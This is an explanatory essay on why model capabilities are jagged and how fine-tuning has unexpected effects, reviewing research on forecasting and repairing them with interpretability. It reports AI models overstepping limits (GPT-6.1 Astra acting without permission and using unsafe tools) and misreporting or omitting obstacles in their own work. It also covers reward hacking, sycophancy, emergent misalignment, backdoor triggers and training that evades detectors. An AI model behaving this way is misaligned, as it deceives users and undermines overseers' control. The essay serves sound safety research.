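Researchers call a model jagged when it matches experts on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*). According to the AI Index, the best models in 2025 answered 93% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, above an expert baseline of 81.2%. But the best model on a test of reading clock faces got 50.1% right, while people got 90.1%.

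OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varies a great deal with the kind of task, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more figures from the same study.

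| Task | Agents succeed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

These numbers don't quite show jaggedness as Morris and colleagues use the term. Writing code for serving models is hard for people too, so the ranking may partly reflect ordinary difficulty. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed as the models improved. Still, an agent that can watch over a training run but usually can't launch one has a different mix of abilities from any human colleague. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes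 that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Where capable models fail probably depends partly on how easily they can check their own work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which researchers had AI agents repair or rewrite scientific programs. In one, a rewritten program for matching fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome agreed with the original in more than 99.8% of cases. In another, a set of quality checks that had taken 15 hours and 34 minutes ran in under 15 minutes. The agents could compare their work with the old programs, but they couldn't reliably judge whether it was scientifically correct.

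Open-ended research offers no such comparison. AI as Normal Technology reports an experiment in which agents spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the original researchers rejected both results. The agents' automated reviews of their own drafts had already raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. As with GPT-4o and its rhyme, identifying the faults didn't lead to fixing them. The agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

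### What lies behind a surprise

A model can fail because it learned a solution that fits the training data but breaks elsewhere, or because the training data lacked what it needed to learn. Developers' inability to foresee these failures doesn't cause them, but it explains why they come as a surprise.

The orbit model is the clearest case of a poor solution, because all 10 million solar systems it trained on obeyed Newton's law. The car wash question is probably another, since the models didn't lack information about cars. The cause of the clock face errors is hard to determine from outside the models. Photographs labeled with the correct time may be scarce, or the models may read the hands by a method that often fails.

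Adding training data can help show whether a failure comes from a gap in the data or from the model having several separate ways of doing the same task. Suppose a developer had trained GPT-3 on more sums about geese. If it then added tractors and teaspoons correctly too, a gap in the data probably caused the failure. If it improved only on geese, the new examples had fixed one of several separate ways of adding. The developer can run this experiment without seeing inside the model, but only after somebody has noticed the problem with geese.

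Sometimes a model fails because it lacks a tool that the task requires. In a clip that R&D World describes, a man asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile and stopped it seconds later, and it told him he had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the voice model lacked the tools to start a timer. Because the reply was as fluent as a correct one, the user could not tell whether the model lacked a tool or had used a faulty method.

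Opacity most directly harms developers' ability to predict what a model will and won't be able to do. Mowshowitz's post on perplexity quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked when OpenAI published its base models' perplexity scores that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A weakness that nobody thought to measure stays hidden until a user runs into it. Better predictions wouldn't by themselves make a model more capable, but developers would know which examples to collect before release.

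### Repair by training, repair by inspection

Most of the failures described here that have since disappeared seem to have done so without anyone finding their cause inside a model. GPT-4 no longer miscounted the farm animals. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks, though a change in the tasks may explain part of the gain. Ordinary progress in training works well on weaknesses that people have already noticed and can score.

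Kumar and colleagues say it isn't clear whether GPT-4 has a single way of adding or enough separate ones to cover the cases that people try. This matters for fine-tuning because improving one method would help with all addition only if the model has no others. Otherwise, the improvement would be limited to the cases that method handles.

Repairs that began with examining a model's internals are harder to find, but there are some. In one case, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to badly translated training examples, though the natural remedy was still to correct the data and retrain the model.

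In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a very small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They copied the relevant parts into a larger network, then trained that network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The new network was accurate and used the copied parts for both operations. Developers would like to build general capabilities in a similar way, starting from a mechanism they understand and training a new ability that relies on it. But a circuit for six-digit arithmetic can be verified against an exact rule, and most of the abilities people want from a language model have no such rule.

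## How well developers can predict what fine-tuning will change

Developers rarely have a verified circuit to work from, so they usually predict what a model will learn by reading the training examples, then test the result after fine-tuning. This works as long as training changes only what the examples appear to teach. In 2025, two experiments and a ChatGPT update showed that training can change much more.

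### Insecure code and malicious answers

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, some of which said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

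To find the cause, the researchers trained other copies on control datasets. A copy trained on secure code did not become malicious, so practice at coding wasn't responsible. A copy trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class also stayed well behaved. A copy trained to comply with harmful requests became more willing to help with them, but it rarely gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The security class control is the most informative because it suggests that the model learned from what the code implied about its author, who was deceiving the user in the original dataset and helping in the security class one.

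Few people saw this coming. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) note that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI, then extended it to wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of these sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the matching correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

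Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it became misaligned in several fields. A reward is a single number and contains no example of a malicious reply, so the model must have learned what one looks like from somewhere else. Smaller models are also susceptible. Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies from one test question to another.

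### A character from the pretraining text

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the source of the malicious answers. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. Then they added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused malicious answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether it stopped them. Ten features had strong effects in both directions.

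The strongest feature was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to role-play. The increase in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Some misaligned versions of o3-mini mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

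One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Malicious characters make bad answers more probable, so training on bad answers strengthens those characters, and the model also picks up their other habits.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how fine-tuning on insecure code could make a model act maliciously. Suppose the odds that a malicious character is writing the reply, rather than a careful assistant, start at 1 to 1,000, and that the malicious character writes insecure code half the time and the assistant 5% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by 10, so after three examples the two are equally likely. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, the assistant would supply it as readily as the malicious character, so the examples wouldn't change the odds.

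Each secure example divides the odds of the malicious character by 1.9, because the assistant writes secure code 95% of the time and the malicious character 50%. With these invented numbers, the malicious character ends up more likely if more than about 22% of the examples are insecure. Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but similar thresholds appear in practice. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad examples were enough to cause misalignment with health advice, and 75% with code.

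Wang and colleagues found the persona feature after fine-tuning had unexpectedly made the model malicious, and they already had a set of questions that brought the behaviour out. They acknowledge that this made their search easier than a real audit. When they ranked the features only by how much their activations rose on the training examples, without the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but somebody would have had to recognise its importance.

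The feature could give earlier warning in future fine-tuning, since it rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the rate of malicious answers was still 0%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona direction before any misaligned model exists, which is better evidence that the persona was there before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web pages for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

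### Numbers that carry a liking for cats

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which even a careful reader would find no flaw in the training data, unlike in emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure, in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune another model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one of Cloud's experiments, training on numbers from a teacher that loved owls raised how often the student named owls from 12% to more than 60%.

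The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model or very similar ones. To see why, suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its output on number sequences is *a* + *b*, and its liking for cats is *a*. A teacher that likes cats has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its output on number sequences is 1. A student with the same starting weights is trained to output 1 as well. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises them together until *a* = *b* = 0.5. The student's liking for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5, although no training example mentioned cats.

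If a student has a different design, in which its liking for cats is *a* − *b*, the same training gives it the same weights but leaves its liking for cats at 0. Training on the numbers passes on the trait only if the student's weights have the same functions as the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the teacher is a slightly altered version of the student's starting model, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

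This matters because developers often train models on text written by other models, sometimes earlier versions of the same one. But the effect may be less general than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small set of additional ones. If that's right, developers who train all the weights have less to worry about. However, the paper tests only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and some of the clearest evidence for the effect came from that service.

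Even a careful reading of the training data can miss what fine-tuning will change. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), searches of a dataset for suspicious words and meanings put the risk at 0%, but training on it raised one model's rate of choosing pandas to 63.4%. A forecast based on the model's activations gave 23.2%, which correctly predicted an increase but underestimated its size.

### Two OpenAI models

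Fine-tuning can also have unexpected effects in released products. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

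Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, though none of them identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI's standard tests looked good but didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. By Sunday, 27 April, early use and complaints had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

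OpenAI had tested the changes in the update one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Two changes that are harmless separately can combine badly. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change makes the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours honesty. If a second change adds another 30%, raising the ratings' share to 60%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so training favours flattery, which testing either change alone would not reveal.

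OpenAI caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. On 28 September 2026, it said it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done.

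After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review to advance from each stage to the next. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a success for behavioural testing, which found the problem before any customer did, but not for prediction, since OpenAI had already paid for the training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would investigate the root cause and reuse the same base model with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. That plan suggests that OpenAI suspected the later training more than the pretraining, though it was still looking for the cause.

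### How often training goes wrong, and how easily developers can undo it

These cases stand out partly because most fine-tuning does roughly what developers intend. None of the sets of correct answers made GPT-4o misaligned in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The largest collection of cases comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, who fine-tuned 17 models on 32 small datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Most of the datasets contained deliberately bad examples. Even so, in only about 22% of the test cases did a particular kind of misbehaviour rise by more than harmless fine-tuning would raise it. (The share of training runs that went wrong in at least one way would be higher.)

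Disappointing gains are a separate problem from unwanted traits. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) points out that developers often spend large budgets on small improvements or end up with a worse model, partly because identical runs can produce different results, as described earlier. So "roughly what developers intend" refers to the direction of the change more than its size.

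Developers can also undo some of the damage with a little more training. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had trained on 6,000 insecure examples and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its malicious answers almost disappeared. The same number of examples of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not quite returned to their original level after more training.

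I think this is strong evidence against the idea that a single bad dataset ruins a model for good. It is weaker evidence that developers can predict what fine-tuning will change, because the researchers knew what they were trying to remove and had questions that revealed it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It gave malicious answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but deceived users more and was more likely to undermine oversight.

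### Forecasts that don't look inside the model

Testing finds problems only after training, so researchers have begun to ask whether they can predict them. Chen and colleagues turned their 17 models and 32 datasets into more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour.

Leading models did badly when the researchers simply showed them 100 of the training examples and asked for the probability that a case would go wrong. Each model's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case that went wrong than to one that didn't, so 50% is no better than chance. The 17 leading models scored between 48% and 65%. The models to be fine-tuned scored 45% when they forecast their own behaviour.

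Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. An AI agent searches the whole dataset and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. Another model reads the report and rates how consistently the data push towards each of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and the highest of these ratings serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the data are. A formula then combines four numbers:

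*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*α* + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*

Here *p* is the probability that the misbehaviour will increase, *α* is how often it increased in earlier training runs, *γ* is its own rating, *B* is the highest rating, and *b* is how often the model already misbehaves in that way. The researchers fitted the weights *w* on 12 weaker models and tested the formula on five stronger ones, with datasets they hadn't used for fitting.

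The formula scored 80%. With equal numbers of cases that went wrong and cases that didn't, it classified 69.7% correctly. Its warnings are less reliable in practice, because most cases don't go wrong. Suppose 220 out of 1,000 cases go wrong, and the formula is right 70% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 154 of the 220, miss 66, and raise 234 false alarms, so about 40% of its warnings will be correct. A developer could use it to decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not to approve a dataset.

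The formula relies almost entirely on *B*, one of the two ratings. In other words, data that are bad in one way tend to make a model bad in several ways. Betley and colleagues had already found this by accident, and the forecast works partly because of that earlier finding. It covers only supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, and it predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples that their method flagged from a real dataset, models usually did better on those questions, but the improvement in open conversations was too small to distinguish from chance.

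OpenAI forecasts at a later point, after training a model but before releasing it. Its method is to have the new model continue real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this predicts what happens after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

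The simulation-based forecasts were less accurate about how often a misbehaviour would occur. For GPT-5.4, they were on average no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, partly because many rates had in fact hardly changed. The worst miss was calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that respond differently, which engineers may be able to fix.

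Both methods can miss a trait that nobody has named. Chen and colleagues ask about 16 known kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues also search the simulated conversations for new kinds, and found that this search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. That is encouraging, but they ran the search after calculator hacking was already known.

### Useful spread and harmful spread

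Fine-tuning is useful because a model learns more than the examples themselves. Developers want a few thousand good answers to improve its replies to millions of other questions, but they can't yet choose which lessons will generalize. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and 120 examples of correct health advice made it stop, even on questions that weren't about health. Both changes presumably happened through the same kind of generalization.

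Training a model to have good traits can also give it harmful ones. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them sycophantic and substantially less accurate. It cites another in which training on a variety of good values made models more inclined to validate whatever users told them.

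Fine-tuning seems to spread a manner or an attitude more readily than a skill. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left other skills essentially unchanged in the experiments described earlier, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice about cars was enough to make a model recommend crime. But general capability also depends on attitudes. An agent can't finish long, unfamiliar tasks unless it persists when something goes wrong, and developers would like that habit to carry over to every kind of work.

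It may be hard for developers to fine-tune a useful behavior into a model without also getting a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned its narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, and found no strong example. Jain described a similar tension at OpenAI between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that carried on without permission, also gave up less often than earlier models. OpenAI hasn't said that one caused the other, but a model that learns to get past obstacles could easily come to treat a missing permission as an obstacle.

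Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work.

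## Whether looking inside a model makes training better

OpenAI tested the finished GPT-6.2 Astra and learned that it leaves known obstacles out of its reports. Developers would save time and money if they could find an unwanted lesson in the training data and remove it before training. Several groups have tried to do this by examining a model's activations or weights. To show that looking inside helps, their methods have to beat cheaper ones that ignore the internals, such as reading the data, changing the prompt or asking another model for a judgement.

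### Forecasting what preference data will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tried to predict the effects of preference training before doing any. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer is better.

The researchers ran the answers through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features became active. Autoencoders often split a broad idea into many narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. They then measured how much more often each group was active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If features for refusing a request are active in 30% of the rejected answers and 10% of the preferred ones, preference training should make the model refuse less often.

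To check the forecasts, they trained the model on Dolci by direct preference optimisation, had it answer prompts from Dolci before and after, and measured how far the activity of each group had moved. Plotting forecast changes against actual ones gave an *R*² of 0.9. *R*² is the share of the variation in the actual changes that a straight line through the points accounts for:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

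With an *R*² of 0.9, the typical error is about a third of what it would be from guessing the average change every time, since √0.1 is about 0.32. But large changes affect *R*² the most. If five groups change by +10, +5, +1, −6 and −10, and the forecasts were +7, +7, −2, −5 and −8, *R*² is about 0.90, even though the third forecast got the direction wrong. A high *R*² is therefore little reassurance to a developer worried about a small but dangerous change.

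The figure also applies only to groups of features measured across the whole dataset. When the researchers forecast what training would teach for one particular kind of prompt, *R*² fell to 0.58, which means their errors were about two-thirds as large as those from guessing the average. Each kind of prompt often made up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. In both cases, the researchers took the test prompts from the training collection and used the same autoencoder to measure the forecast and the outcome. Any change that the autoencoder's features don't capture would therefore not show up as an error.

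Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for general readers, argues that a language model reading the data would have to guess what another model will learn, whereas activations allow a direct measurement. The forecast is essentially a count of what appears in preferred and rejected answers, and a language model could also label topics and count them. The argument is plausible but still needs a test, because the main results compare the forecasts with the trained model, not with a language model's forecasts.

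The method is most impressive for what it found. Preference training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers traced this to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a request framed as fiction. Training also made the model give more web links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. It made the model flatter people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, though tests of flattery in general showed little change. One group of pairs rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. Developers would be unlikely to write a test for that, and the forecasts described earlier would have missed it because they cover 16 known kinds of misbehaviour.

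Ai2, the research institute behind Dolci and the Olmo models, points out that its open training pipeline let Goodfire change one component at a time and compare the result with the official models.

### Taking a lesson out

Once developers know which lesson they don't want, they need a way to remove it and keep the rest. Bhalla and colleagues start from a known result about preference training. In the ideal case, it changes the probability of each answer like this:

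new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose *β* is 1 and one answer earns a reward one unit higher than another, 0.6 of it for being correct and 0.4 for containing links. Training multiplies that answer's probability relative to the other's by e^1, or about 2.7. Links account for a factor of 1.5 and correctness for a factor of 1.8. If the developer subtracts the 0.4 for links from the reward, only the factor of 1.8 remains. This is reward shaping, and the score for links can come from a feature or from a linear probe.

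Developers can also delete the examples, or even the individual tokens, that teach the unwanted trait. Another option, inoculation prompting, doesn't require looking inside the model. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the trait, then remove it afterwards. Because the instruction accounts for the trait in the training examples, the model has less to learn from them.

Persona vectors do something similar inside the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, in research with Anthropic. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of a trait. The model writes answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and researchers subtract the average activations for the second set from the average for the first. Anthropic's researchers used a similar subtraction to isolate Sonnet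 4.5's awareness of tests.

Developers can then measure how far a model's activations lie along this vector to detect when fine-tuning has strengthened the trait. They can also take the same measurement on the training answers before fine-tuning. If these lie further along the vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts, training will probably strengthen the trait.

To prevent this, researchers add the vector during training. Suppose the training answers have a flattery level of 1 and the model is at 0.2. Ordinary training would change the weights until the model reached 1. If the researchers make up the missing 0.8 by adding the vector, training doesn't need to change the weights to increase flattery. When the researchers stop adding the vector, the model goes back to 0.2.

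Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a concept from the activations while the model trains:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

If *h* is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept's direction *v* is (1, 0), *h*′ is (0, 4), so the model has to learn the task without that concept. Of these methods, this one comes closest to letting a developer choose a general rule. The developer whose examples always put the larger number second could, in principle, remove the direction for a number's position, and the model would have to learn something else, perhaps a real comparison. But she would first have to know that position was the problem, and if she knew that, she could instead swap the order in some of her pairs. Removing the concept is most useful when she can't easily write examples that contradict it.

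Bhalla and colleagues point out that earlier tests of such methods mostly used small artificial datasets with a planted flaw. They tried their own versions in a full training pipeline. First they planted traits in 5% of the training prompts. One trait was a fondness for goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a standard set of tasks. Reward shaping, steering with a vector and inoculation prompting all substantially reduced the planted traits. Deleting tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. So for a trait that researchers could put into words, a prompt worked about as well as tools that look inside the model.

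The tools had a clearer advantage in restoring the safeguards that Dolci had weakened. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. A larger reward correction can teach a model more caution than the data contain, whereas deleting data can only stop it from learning something.

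Removing one trait tended to affect related ones. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold type, emojis and tables also became rarer, because a probe trained to detect bold type had in effect learned to detect decorated text. Single autoencoder features were more selective but removed less. The behaviours tied to particular prompts were even harder to reduce. The best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Deleting the questionable stories from the preference data didn't stop the model from writing such stories, probably because the supervised fine-tuning data contained many more.

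### Rewards read from a model's activations

Developers find it hard to use reinforcement learning for factual accuracy because a computer can't check a biography the way it can check a proof or a program. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, derived a reward from the model itself. A model may internally represent a claim as doubtful even when it states the claim confidently, and a probe can detect this.

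The researchers worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or invented. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning made higher-scoring ones more likely.

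The complete system invented 58% fewer facts than the original model, but much of that reduction didn't come from fine-tuning. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model writing better answers unaided. Another 35 came from the model being more careful in the rest of an answer after a correction was inserted partway through, and the last 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and corrections but no extra training, the original model invented roughly 31% fewer facts.

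Gemma produced 256 possible responses to each flagged claim. Choosing among them with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own written scores. Gemma's activations therefore contained better information about its mistakes than its written judgements did.

The researchers estimate that using Gemini as the judge throughout training would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, while the probes cost about $3,800. But the probes learned to reproduce Gemini's verdicts from its labels, so the method still needs a person or model that can recognise a good answer. Gemini also graded the final results, although the researchers audited its labels by hand. The monitoring caught 56% of the facts that the trained model invented, and the model mishandled 42% of the ones that were caught.

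### Whether training defeats the detector

Many safety researchers think developers should never train a model on the output of an interpretability tool. Suppose a probe multiplies two activations by 1 and 0 and adds the results. When the model is about to invent a fact, its activations are (0.9, 0), so the probe outputs 0.9. If training penalises high outputs, the model can learn to invent fewer facts. It can also keep inventing them while its activations shift to (0, 0.9), for which the probe outputs 0. Training rewards both changes equally, but after the second, the probe no longer detects invented facts. This is why Amodei wants developers to keep such tools for testing.

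Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar. When they strengthened refusals by steering the model with a refusal vector during training, the same vector had less effect afterwards. Computing a new vector from the trained model only partly solved the problem. The vector stayed usable when they instead steered on the rejected answers, to cancel what the model would otherwise learn from the data.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the idea fail. It tries to avoid working against what the data push the model to learn, and to keep the model from evading the detector. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text written by the model in training. The model in training could not increase its reward just by changing its own activations, because the copy's activations changed only if the text did.

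The probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. About 85% of the claims they flagged were invented, and choosing corrections with these activations worked as well as with the frozen copy's. The model had not avoided the penalty by becoming vague, since it made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that training always ruins a detector. But it comes from one behaviour in one medium-sized model, and Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the result. A frozen copy also blocks only one way of cheating. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the copy, as models sometimes learn to please a human judge. Filtering the data beforehand is less risky, because the model's reward never depends on the detector's reading.

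Goodfire also suggests using different tools for training and for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, but slower, more thorough ones are practical for examining a finished model once. The company calls this idea hypothetical and admits that the tools may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, in which case training that makes one unreliable could make the others unreliable too. Training could also push an unwanted behaviour into the part of the model that none of the tools can read, which is large by present estimates.

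### Simple probes against readable features

Features as rewards used probes rather than a dictionary of readable features, and Google DeepMind's experience suggests that this was a sensible choice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the test that helped persuade the company to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. They trained detectors to spot harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's rules. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts that included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless lookalikes, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

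The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. The team had expected readable features to do better there, because a linear probe uses all the activations and so has more chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. No single feature could separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training and distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder must have discarded information that the task needed.

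The autoencoder did help the team find flaws in its data. The harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and a detector could have relied on those differences. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that simple methods could uncover similar problems, and that probes built on autoencoders didn't consistently beat ordinary ones.

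A linear probe also looks inside the model, so these results don't show that internals are useless. But the probe gives only a number, which a developer can use to catch harmful requests or reward accurate answers without knowing how the model represents harmfulness or accuracy. These successes therefore depend more on having access to the model's internals than on understanding them.

Developers also can't always correct a problem they can detect. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two models 400 short patient cases, 144 of them with a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the 144 in its answers, while a linear probe on its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time. The researchers then tried to correct the answers by changing the activations while the model ran. Their best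 attempt corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Steering with autoencoder features changed nothing, though they had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 activations, which is very few.

The study didn't include fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out that the probe would have made a good reward. A hospital could also use the probe's reading instead of the model's answer, which would solve the practical problem for this task without improving the model.

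### Choosing which weights to train

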